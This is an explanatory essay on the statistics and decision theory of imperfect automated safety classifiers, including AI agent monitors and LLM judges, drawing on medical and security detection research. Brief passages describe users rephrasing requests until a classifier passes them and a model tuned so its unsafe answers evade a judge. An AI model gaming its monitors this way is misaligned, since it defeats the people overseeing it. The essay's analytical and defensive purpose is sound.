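# When to trust and when to distrust an imperfect automated safety classifier

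## What an automated safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

An automated safety classifier is software that labels an input, an output, an action or a user account as safe or unsafe. AI companies place them between a chatbot and its users, between a coding agent and the computer it works on, and inside the tests that help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Some classifiers are small models trained for one job, while others are general-purpose language models that follow a written policy.

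All safety classifiers make errors, and better engineering reduces these errors but can't eliminate them, because the evidence for a yes-or-no judgement is usually ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Wherever a doctor sets the cut-off, some healthy eyes will be flagged or some diseased eyes will be missed. The same holds for a classifier that scores commands or chat messages, so the practical problem is to work out when a label that is sometimes wrong still improves a decision, and when people would do better without it.

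### Acting, alerting and measuring

The effect of a classifier's error depends on how its label is used. In the simplest case, the classifier acts alone. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then allows or blocks the next command. The user is consulted only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A classifier that watches a running system like this is called a monitor. A miss lets a dangerous command run, while a false alarm blocks a harmless one, and the agent usually finds another way.

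Other classifiers alert a person, who then decides what to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag ChatGPT conversations and accounts that may break the company's rules, including those on violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context and then ban the user, escalate the case or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without grasping intent. A false alarm takes a reviewer's time and reduces a user's privacy. Reviewers don't learn of the classifier's misses, because they never see those conversations.

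A classifier can also measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Researchers send the model harmful requests, and a second language model, the LLM judge, grades each answer as harmful or harmless. The share graded harmful is the model's "attack success rate". The judge doesn't block answers or warn anyone, but its errors affect this rate, which other people use to compare models.

### Four outcomes, and why "99% accurate" says little

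Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 actions of an AI agent and that 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe. That share is the base rate. The monitor flags 80% of the unsafe actions (its hit rate) and 1% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Every action then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
| Safe | about 100 false alarms | about 9,890 correct passes | 9,990 |
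| Total | about 108 | about 9,892 | 10,000 |

The rows of the table give the hit rate, 8 of 10, and the false-alarm rate, 100 of 9,990. Someone who has just received an alarm needs the first column instead, which shows that 8 of the 108 flags are right, about 7%. This share is the positive predictive value, and confusing it with the hit rate is the most common mistake in the subject. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity". Machine-learning researchers call it "recall" and call the positive predictive value "precision".

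The monitor correctly labels 9,898 of the 10,000 actions, so its maker could truthfully claim 99% accuracy. But when unsafe actions are rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare they are. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 9,990 times, or 99.9%, and would be worthless because it would miss all 10 unsafe actions.

The same problem occurs in real evaluations. For *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one person wrote 54 test items, labelled them for safety risk, and compared the labels with those of an LLM judge. The two agreed on 72.2% of the items, less than the 79.6% that a judge would have reached by always giving the most common answer. The LLM judge matched the human label on none of the 11 items that carried a risk. Fifty-four items with a single labeller are weak evidence about LLM judges in general, but they are enough to show that the agreement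 percentage is a poor measure of how well this judge detects risk.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. A positive result means about a 1% chance of illness. The paper then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught all of those would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its hit rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate because there are so many more harmless records. The same is true of the agent monitor. Raising its hit rate from 80% to 100% would lift the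 share of correct flags from 7% to 9%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 44%.

The monitor can still be useful though only 7% of the actions it flags are unsafe. A person who inspects the 108 flagged actions will come across 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, compared with an average of about 0.1 if they inspected 108 actions at random. Whether finding 8 unsafe actions justifies inspecting 100 safe ones depends on how bad each kind of error is, which is a question for decision theory.

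### How much a flag should change one's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates that an action is unsafe. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 80% over 1%, or 80. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) shows doctors how to use it by multiplying the odds before a test by the ratio to get the odds after it. The odds that one of the agent's actions is unsafe are 1 to 999 before a flag and 80 to 999 after it, which is the 7% in the table. If 1 action in 10 were unsafe, the same flag would mean a 90% chance that the action was unsafe. At a ratio of 1, a flag is equally likely on safe and unsafe cases, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical testing, calls such a test useless.

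The lack of a flag is also informative. The corresponding ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of safe cases that pass, 20% over 99%, or about one-fifth. An unflagged action's risk therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 5,000.

This arithmetic carries over to a new setting only if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, which is not safe to assume for AI classifiers. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the usual view that these rates are generally stable for a given test, while predictive values change with the base rate. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports very different false-alarm rates for classifiers that guard a language model against attempts to make it break its safety rules. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard exam set, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder set. If the hit rate were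 the same in both settings, a flag would be about 17 times weaker as evidence on the GPQA questions. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the cases as well as the classifier, and a published rate can mislead if the cases change between validation and use, which is known as distribution shift.

### A real judge's table

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio language models refuse harmful requests, reports a full outcome table for the LLM judge that graded it. Human annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against their labels, the judge had 183 hits, 3 misses, 43 false alarms and 271 correct passes. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3 in 500, which divides by all the answers. The usual miss rate divides by only the unsafe answers, which gives 3 of 186, or 1.6%, and is still low. The false-alarm rate divides by only the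 safe answers, which gives 43 of 314, or 14%.

In this sample, 81% of the judge's flags were correct, largely because 37% of the answers were unsafe. If the judge missed unsafe answers and flagged safe ones at the same rates in a stream where 1 answer in 100 was unsafe, about 7% of its flags would be correct.

For a judge used as a measuring instrument, the effect on the total matters more than any single flag:

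reported unsafe share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The humans found 37% of the answers unsafe, while the judge labelled 45% unsafe. *SARSteer* concludes that the method's true benefit is, if anything, larger than the measured one, because the judge errs towards "unsafe". That follows if the judge errs at the same rates with the method on and off. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. That gap is about 0.85 here, so the measured benefit is slightly smaller than the true one. But a method that changes the style of the answers can also change the judge's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, similarly notes that a reported rise in an attack's success may come from more false alarms by the judge, with no increase in harm.

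### Thresholds, the curve and d-prime

Many classifiers compute a score and flag every case that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases but also raises more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If doctors order further tests whenever the estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, they might catch 95% and alarm 50%.

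Those pairs could describe a better and a worse test or one test at two settings, and the difference is hard to see by eye. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold shows which is true. The resulting curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, bows upward between the corner where the test flags nothing and the corner where it flags everything. A useless test follows the straight diagonal between those corners, and better tests have higher curves.

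A common single-number summary is d-prime, the distance between the average score of unsafe cases and the average score of safe ones, in units of their spread. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The two breast-screening settings score 1.68 and 1.64, so they lie on almost the same curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. They differ in how readily they flag a scan, but hardly at all in how well they distinguish scans with cancer from those without. The likelihood ratio of a positive result still falls from 4 to 1.9 between the two settings, because it depends on the threshold.

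The agent monitor has a d-prime of about 3.17. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same monitor can produce any of these records over the 10,000 actions:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe actions caught, of 10 | Safe actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.08% | 5 | about 8 | 39% |
| As in the example | 80% | 1% | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
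| Lenient | 95% | 6.4% | 9.5 on average | about 640 | 1.5% |

A hit rate on its own, or a share of correct flags on its own, is therefore a poor basis for comparing two products.

D-prime can mislead because it assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe items are spread equally widely. Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 31 airport security officers searched X-ray images of bags, sometimes normally and sometimes under instruction to call more bags suspicious. Their d-prime fell under that instruction, though their eyesight and training had not changed. This is probably because some weapons are much easier to spot than others, which spreads the scores of dangerous bags more widely than those of harmless ones. Unsafe AI outputs also range from blatant to subtle, so a small difference in d-prime between classifiers running at very different thresholds is weak evidence that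 one is better. Comparing their full curves, where available, is more reliable.

### Where the true labels come from

All the figures so far depend on knowing which cases were truly unsafe. Swets and colleagues warn that the system being tested must not help determine this, because it would then be graded partly against its own output. This happens easily in live operation. Reviewers who open only flagged cases can fill in the first column of the table, which gives the share of flags that are correct, but they learn nothing about misses. To find the agent monitor's two misses, they would have to read through unflagged actions, of which only one in 5,000 is a miss. Operating records therefore often give a usable figure for precision but none for the hit rate.

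### Better than what?

Deciding whether to use a classifier requires comparing four arrangements: no signal, a person alone, the classifier alone, and a person with the classifier. The classifier's error rates alone are not enough to make this comparison.

In the example, all ten unsafe actions run if nothing checks them. The classifier alone stops eight of them but also blocks about 100 safe actions. A person who reads every command carefully might stop nine, while a person who clicks "approve" out of habit might stop three. The classifier would therefore stop more unsafe actions than the habitual approver but fewer than the careful reader, so whether it improves safety depends on what it replaces.

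How well a person and a classifier perform together depends on how their work is combined. If the person sees only flagged actions and recognises 90% of the unsafe ones among them, the pair stops about seven unsafe actions, fewer than the classifier would alone, though the person can also release most of the 100 harmless actions. If the person reads everything and either party can block an action, the pair could miss only 2% of the unsafe actions if their errors were independent. Their errors will rarely be independent, because people act when an alarm sounds (compliance) and relax when it is silent (reliance). The pair's performance therefore has to be measured by testing the two together.

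"Better than nothing" and "better than a person" are therefore different claims. Anthropic reports that its command-blocking classifier missed 17% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and acknowledges that how good this is depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement for users who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step back for users who check each command carefully. Without checks, every dangerous action runs, so comparing the classifier with no checks requires a set of labelled cases and some estimate of the harm from false alarms. Comparing it with a person requires people to work through similar cases under conditions close to their normal work.

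The comparison also depends on which person is chosen. Anthropic notes that users accept 93% of approval prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, announces that classifier approval is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It also describes tests of whether the classifier is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. A classifier that is safer than the average user may still be less safe than a careful one. Where the classifier only advises, as with flagged conversations, the no-signal baseline is how well the same reviewers would do without the flags, and the classifier has to improve on that.

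## The theory of acting on a noisy signal

### When blocking beats allowing everything

Judging whether a classifier is worth using means putting its hits and its false alarms on one scale. Suppose that the classifier blocks every case it flags, and that without it every case would go through. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Each hit prevents harm worth B, each false alarm costs C in lost work or annoyance, and running the classifier costs k per case. Hits make up a share p·h of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − p)·f, so the average gain per case is

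net gain = p·h·B − (1 − p)·f·C − k

Misses and correct passes don't appear in the formula because those cases go through with or without the classifier. If running costs are negligible, the gain is positive when

h/f > ((1 − p)/p) · (C/B)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the odds that a case is safe multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit. A classifier therefore needs to distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones more reliably when danger is rare or when interruptions do more harm.

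The monitor from the earlier example checks 10,000 agent actions, of which 10 are unsafe. Its likelihood ratio is 80 and the odds that an action is safe are 999 to 1, so the monitor is worth using if preventing one unsafe action is worth at least 999/80, or about 12.5, false alarms. Counting gives the same answer, since the monitor produces about 100 false alarms and 8 hits. If a false alarm takes one minute of a programmer's time, a hit has to save at least 12.5 minutes. Preventing the deletion of a customer database easily saves that much, but keeping a stray file out of the wrong folder probably doesn't. If running each check uses resources worth a thousandth of a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 13.7 false alarms per hit.

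Medical statisticians use the same calculation to decide whom to treat. According to Rousson and Zumbrunn's *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), a doctor should treat a patient if the expected profit from treating a sick person exceeds the expected loss from treating a healthy one. In the notation used here, that means acting whenever the chance that a case is unsafe exceeds C/(B + C). The paper traces the average profit per prediction back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Dividing this average by B gives the net benefit, which depends on B and C only through their ratio, so neither has to be estimated separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) writes net benefit in terms of the base rate and the two error rates, and proves that it measures, up to constants, how far a classifier falls short of perfect decisions.

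*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that acting on the flags beats doing nothing exactly when the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, exceeds C/(B + C). This makes the condition simpler to apply, because operators need only the flags they have reviewed. If a hit is worth 12.5 false alarms, the threshold is 1/13.5, or 7.4%, which equals the monitor's positive predictive value. The result is unreliable when there are few flags, and Hoessly advises reporting its uncertainty. He also warns that the calculation is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits.

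The break-even point changes when the cases change. If only 1 action in 10,000 were unsafe, a hit would have to be worth 125 false alarms, up from 12.5. If the share of unsafe actions stayed the same but the false-alarm rate rose 17-fold, as it did between the two exam sets in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a hit would have to be worth more than 200.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The same formula helps set the threshold. The table below shows the net gain over 10,000 actions at the monitor's strict, middle and lenient settings, for four values of a hit. The unit of gain is the loss from one false alarm.

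| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Hit worth 10 | Hit worth 50 | Hit worth 100 | Hit worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 8 | 42 | 242 | 492 | 4,992 |
| Middle | 8 | 100 | −20 | 300 | 700 | 7,900 |
| Lenient | 9.5 | 640 | −545 | −165 | 310 | 8,860 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 3 more unsafe actions and adds 92 false alarms, or about 31 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle setting to the lenient one adds 360 false alarms for each extra catch. An operator should lower the threshold only while the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that the best setting on the ROC curve is the point where the slope equals ((1 − p)/p) · (C/B). This expression is the right side of the break-even condition, applied here to the last few cases flagged rather than to all of them together.

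Choosing the setting with the most reliable flags can be a mistake. At the strict setting, 39% of flags are correct, compared with 7% at the middle setting. But the middle setting gains more if the benefit of one hit equals the harm of 50 false alarms, because the gain depends on both the number of flags and the share that are correct.

A popular rule in medical testing picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Among these three settings it would pick the lenient one, which is worse than having no monitor if a hit is worth 50 false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn found the same problem in data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, about 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The Youden rule put the threshold at a predicted risk of 31%. For a doctor whose own threshold was much above or below that, following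 the rule did worse than treating nobody or treating everybody, respectively.

### When the default is to hold everything

Some operators start from the opposite default. They hold every action until a person has approved it, and consider using a classifier to release the actions that it doesn't flag. Each safe action released now saves the cost C of holding it, and each unsafe action released causes harm B:

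net gain = (1 − p)·(1 − f)·C − p·(1 − h)·B − k

With no running costs, releasing the unflagged cases is better than holding everything when (1 − f)/(1 − h) exceeds (p/(1 − p)) · (B/C). The monitor would release about 9,890 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones, so using it is better than holding everything as long as one unsafe action does less harm than holding 4,945 safe ones. Combined with the earlier result, this means the operator should allow everything if an unsafe action is less than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm, hold everything if it is more than about 4,945 times as bad, and use the monitor in between.

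That upper limit assumes that human review would have stopped both of the unsafe actions the monitor missed. If the reviewer approves out of habit and stops only 30% of unsafe actions, dropping the review gives up less protection, and the limit rises to about 16,500. This figure assumes that the reviewer does no worse on the actions the monitor misses than on other unsafe actions.

The evidence needed to justify releasing cases is harder to get than the evidence needed to justify blocking them. By Hoessly's equivalent condition, a classifier beats treating everyone only if the true rate of unsafe cases among those it passes is below C/(B + C). An operator cannot estimate that rate by reviewing flagged cases. An operator who read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and found none unsafe could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 was unsafe.

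When poor calibration makes a classifier overstate risk, it flags many safe cases, and blocking everything it flags can be worse than the default of allowing everything. If it understates risk instead, unsafe cases are among those it clears, and releasing them all can be worse than the default of holding everything.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal decision maker

The table shows that a monitor that automatically blocks what it flags loses value when a hit is worth only 10 false alarms. A person who received the same flags could ignore them and lose nothing. The statistician I. J. Good turned this observation into a theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history, which includes an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by the statistician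 Leonard Savage.

For each act a and each possible reading k of a signal, let g(a, k) be the expected value of choosing a when the reading is k, weighted by the chance of that reading. Someone who decides without looking must choose one act for all readings. Someone who looks can choose a different act for each reading. Their expected values are:

without the signal: the largest value, over acts, of the sum of g(a, k) over readings

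with the signal: the sum, over readings, of the largest g(a, k) available at that reading

The expected value of a decision is never lower with the signal than without it, because a person who sees the signal can still make the same choice at every reading. It is strictly higher unless one act is best at every reading.

The monitor's outcomes make this concrete. Suppose that an unsafe action does as much harm as 50 false alarms. The losses, again counted in false alarms, are:

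| Group | Loss if allowed | Loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (8 unsafe, 100 safe) | 400 | 100 |
| Not flagged (2 unsafe, 9,890 safe) | 100 | 9,890 |
| All actions | 500 | 9,990 |

Without the flags, the best policy is to allow everything, which loses 500. With them, the best policy is to block the flagged group and allow the rest, which loses 200. The flags are therefore worth 300. If an unsafe action were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, allowing the flagged group would lose 80 and blocking it would lose 100. The best policy would then be to allow both groups, so the flags would be worth nothing, even though a flag would still raise the probability that an action is unsafe from 0.1% to 7%.

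A signal can therefore be informative and still have no value for a decision. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that Good's theorem may be false as a general rule, and that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it creates that dependence. If a company would release a new model whatever score its LLM judge produced, the judge does not help with the release decision, although the score might still be useful to outsiders.

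Good's result compares having a signal with having none. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell compared two signals, which he called experiments. The first experiment is more informative than the second if a decision maker can achieve with it every result achievable with the second, whatever the choices and the losses. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when someone could reproduce the second experiment by adding noise to the first one's readings, which economists call garbling.

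QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that fits a safety classifier well. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of unsafe cases "dangerous", 30% "unclear" and 10% "fine", and for safe cases the percentages are reversed. If its operator forces a yes-or-no answer by flipping a coin for each unclear case, the resulting flag has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. When half of all cases are unsafe, a case labeled "dangerous" has an 86% chance of being unsafe, while a flagged case has only a 75% chance. Someone who acts only when the risk is above 80% could use the three labels but not the flag, and no later processing of the flag can recover the information lost in the coin flips.

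For the same reason, a score is at least as useful as a flag derived from it, provided the user knows how to interpret the score. For problems with two states, such as safe and unsafe, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) describes the ranking in terms of the two kinds of error. One classifier is at least as good as another for every user if its ROC curve is never lower. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does.

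### Where the assumptions fail

Good's theorem concerns an idealised person, and Skyrms lists its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must take no money, time or effort, and it must leave both the world and the available choices unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a change to the world with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The decision maker must also know that they will update their beliefs correctly and then pick the best act. Using a safety classifier can violate each of these conditions, and some violations are common enough to reverse the theorem's conclusion.

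People rarely know the error rates. The theorem's gain is calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose an operator believes the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1%, but it is 5% on the company's own code. If a hit is worth 50 false alarms, the operator will act on the flags and expect a net gain worth 300 false alarms. Instead, the monitor will raise about 500 false alarms, and the operator will lose the equivalent of 100 false alarms compared with ignoring it.

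People sometimes have no best guess about the rates, only a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise beliefs. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with such beliefs under plausible decision rules. For example, a cautious reviewer might judge every option by its worst case. She knows that the false-alarm rate is 1%, but the hit rate could be anything from 0 to 80%. Once a flag appears, the risk could be as high as 7%, so she blocks the action. In advance, however, she can tell that this policy would add 100 false alarms and prevent no harm if the hit rate were zero, so by her own standard she would rather not see the flags. Validation on labelled cases is valuable partly because it narrows the range of possible hit rates.

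Reviewing flags also takes time. To find one unsafe action, a reviewer has to read an average of 13 or 14 flags at the middle setting and 68 at the lenient setting. Suppose the reviewer can read only 108 flags a day. At the middle setting that covers all of them, including the 8 hits. At the lenient setting there are about 650 flags, and a random 108 of them would contain between one and two hits on average. Lowering the threshold would therefore raise the monitor's hit rate but sharply reduce the number of unsafe actions the reviewer finds. Sorting the queue by score avoids most of this loss, so it is useful to keep the score as well as the flag.

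People who relax because they have a monitor may no longer meet the requirement of choosing well after seeing the signal. The careful reader in the earlier example stops nine unsafe actions in ten without help. Suppose that, with the monitor, they respond correctly to all eight of its hits but catch fewer than half of the actions it misses. Together they stop fewer than nine, so the reader would have done better alone. A tired person may stop looking when there is no flag, whereas an ideal decision maker would treat the absence of a flag as a modest reduction in risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and weigh the remaining risk against the effort of reading on.

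Good's theorem also assumes that the new signal adds to the old evidence. In practice a classifier often replaces an existing signal, so the two must be compared. Suppose that, over 10,000 actions, a careful reader stops nine unsafe actions with no false alarms, while the monitor stops eight and raises 100 false alarms. If stopping an unsafe action is worth 50 false alarms, the reader's work is worth 450 false alarms and the monitor's 300. If a false alarm takes one minute to handle, that difference of 150 makes the reader worth keeping only if reading an action takes less than about 0.9 seconds. If stopping an unsafe action is worth 10,000 false alarms, the limit rises to about one minute. Replacing careful human review is therefore much easier to justify where mistakes are easy to repair than where they are catastrophic.

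Finally, the people or systems being judged may adapt. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A user who wants forbidden help can rephrase a request until it passes. If a classifier catches 80% of such messages and each attempt is independent, at least one of five versions will get through 67% of the time. The classifier flags the failed attempts, so an operator can recover some of the lost protection by counting flags per account.

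This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a developer adjusts a model to lower the share of its answers that an LLM judge flags as unsafe, and the judge has an 80% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. When 10% of the answers are unsafe, the judge flags 8.9% of all answers. If the adjustments only lead the model to phrase unsafe answers in ways that halve the judge's hit rate, the flagged share falls to 4.9% while the true share stays at 10%. A judge that worked well on the original model can therefore be unreliable for comparing it with the adjusted one.

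Adaptation can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If a monitor deters nine out of ten people who would otherwise misuse a system, the base rate falls tenfold and the share of flags that are correct drops from 7% to less than 1%. Someone who looked only at that share might remove a monitor that was deterring most misuse. The net-gain formula omits deterrence because it takes the base rate as fixed, so an operator who suspects deterrence has to compare behaviour with and without the monitor.

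### Combining two detectors

When a person and a classifier both judge the same case, the decision can draw on both. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out seven models of how a person might use an automated aid. The best possible rule takes a weighted average of the two scores, giving the more sensitive detector more weight. If their errors are independent, the combined d-prime is

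√(d₁² + d₂²)

If the scores of two detectors are each scaled to have a random spread of 1 and weighted by the detector's d-prime, their sum separates safe from unsafe cases by d₁² + d₂² on average. The sum's random spread is √(d₁² + d₂²), because the variances of independent errors add. Dividing the separation by the spread gives a combined d-prime of √(d₁² + d₂²), so detectors with d-primes of 1.0 and 1.5 reach 1.8 together.

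The table applies six of the rules to a person with a d-prime of 1.0 and an aid with a d-prime of 1.5, assuming their errors are independent and neither is biased towards "safe" or "unsafe".

| Rule for combining the two judgements | Combined d-prime |
|---|---|
| Average the scores with the best weights | 1.80 |
| Average the scores with equal weights | 1.77 |
| Flag if either one flags | 1.56 |
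| Always follow the better detector | 1.50 |
| On disagreement, follow the aid as often as it is usually right | 1.38 |
| On disagreement, flip a coin | 1.24 |

Weighting the person and the aid equally loses very little here, so a team doesn't need to know precisely which is better. Settling disagreements at random is worse than leaving the decision to the aid. The remaining model suits an aid that gives only a yes or a no. The person requires less evidence of their own after a flag and more when there is no flag. The size of the shift depends on the aid's predictive values. People in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments came closest to the least efficient rules.

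Independence is a strong assumption. If two detectors are equally good and their scores err in the same direction, averaging cancels less of the noise. Let r be the correlation between their errors among cases of the same kind, safe or unsafe. Adding the two scores doubles the separation between the groups, while the variance becomes 2 + 2r. The combined d-prime is therefore

d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

Two detectors that each have a d-prime of 1.5 have a combined d-prime of 2.12 when the correlation between them, r, is 0, 1.73 when r is 0.5, and 1.58 when r is 0.8. When r is 1, the second detector adds nothing.

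Adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem. With n equally good detectors, the multiplier is √(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)), which never exceeds 1/√r. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of LLM judges would do no better than two independent ones. A developer who asks ten copies of a similar model to vote may therefore get much less protection than ten independent votes would give.

### Layers that miss the same cases

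Safety systems often stack classifiers so that a case must pass all of them. Multiplying the classifiers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. For example, two monitors that each miss 20% of unsafe actions would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, which they apply to a doctor and a computer examining breast X-rays:

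chance that both miss = (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are hard for one monitor are also hard for the other. Suppose that half of the unsafe actions are obvious and half are disguised. Each monitor misses 2% of the obvious ones and 38% of the disguised ones, an average of 20%. Even if the monitors err independently within each group, both miss 0.04% of the obvious actions and 14.4% of the disguised ones. Their joint miss rate is 7.2%, nearly double the 4% we would get by multiplying their average miss rates.

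A second monitor also roughly doubles the false alarms, from 100 to 199 per 10,000 actions, if the two monitors' false alarms are independent. If their misses are independent too, the second monitor catches 1.6 more unsafe actions, with about 62 added false alarms for each. With the disguised actions, it catches only 1.3 more, with about 78 false alarms for each. The first monitor raised 12.5 false alarms for each unsafe action it caught, so an operator could reasonably install one monitor and reject an identical second one.

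A second detector is more useful if it is strong where the first is weak. Strigini and colleagues point out that an algorithm that finds the cancers doctors tend to overlook could be very useful even if it did much worse on the others. Suppose a reviewer catches every obvious unsafe action but misses 20% of the disguised ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One classifier misses 5% of the obvious actions and 35% of the disguised ones, or 20% overall. Another misses 50% of the obvious actions and 10% of the disguised ones, or 30% overall. If either the reviewer or the classifier can block an action, and they err independently within each group, the reviewer and the first classifier together miss 3.5% of unsafe actions. The reviewer and the second classifier miss only 1%, so a buyer who compared the classifiers by their overall miss rates would choose the wrong one.

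So far this section has assumed that the classifier doesn't affect the reviewer's performance. Strigini and colleagues begin with a model that makes the same assumption, in which a doctor first examines X-rays without the computer's marks and then looks at the features it has marked. The doctor and computer together fail if both overlook the signs of cancer, or if at least one notices them but the doctor wrongly judges them harmless. The second kind of failure can also happen in AI monitoring, when a reviewer opens a flagged conversation and dismisses a real threat. But Strigini and colleagues doubt that doctors notice features and judge them in separate steps, or that the computer's marks leave their judgement unaffected.

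Their preferred model makes fewer assumptions. It splits the doctor's failures according to what the computer did:

chance of failure = (doctor's miss rate after a computer hit × computer's hit rate) + (doctor's miss rate after a computer miss × computer's miss rate)

They illustrate it with invented numbers of a realistic size, for patients who do have cancer:

| Type of case | Share of cancers in practice | Computer misses | Doctor misses after a computer miss | Doctor misses after a computer hit |
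|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

The doctor and computer together miss 18.9% of the cancers. Nine in ten cancers are easy cases, but cutting the computer's miss rate on them by 90% lowers the combined miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. The doctor's results hardly depend on the computer in easy cases, but in difficult ones a computer miss raises the doctor's miss rate from 40% to 90%. Even if the computer never missed a cancer, the pair would still miss 16.6%, because doctors sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

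The gap between 40% and 90% doesn't prove that the computer influences the doctor. Strigini and colleagues warn that a group labelled "difficult" may contain some cases that both the doctor and the computer can detect and others that neither can. The two would then agree even if the doctor ignored the computer. Separating the computer's influence from shared difficulty requires finer groups of cases or a comparison with the same doctors working unaided.

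The model also shows why trial results can be misleading. Less than 1% of cases in ordinary cancer screening are cancers, so trials include a much higher proportion to avoid taking too long. In the example, a trial in which 20% of the cancers were difficult would record a miss rate of 23.5%, compared with 18.9% in practice. Reweighting the types of case corrects for that difference. It can't correct for doctors who search differently when they know that cancer is common, and the same would apply to testers who know that an unusual number of commands are dangerous.

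Changes in behaviour can easily cancel a technical improvement. The computer that was better at easy cases lowered the pair's miss rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If doctors trusted it more and their miss rate after a correct mark on an easy case rose from 14% to 14.3%, the benefit would disappear. Strigini and colleagues think doctors may not relax like this, because cancers and computer misses are so rare that few doctors would notice the improvement. Reviewers of AI agents are in a similar position if unsafe actions are rare, but their trust may depend on what they have heard about a monitor as well as on the errors they have seen.

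## Laboratory experiments on people using imperfect alarms and aids

Decision theory can be used to calculate the most an ideal reviewer could gain from an imperfect flag. Psychologists have measured what real people gain. They usually give volunteers a simulated cockpit, drone or baggage scanner with an aid that is sometimes wrong, and compare their results with those of people working without the aid.

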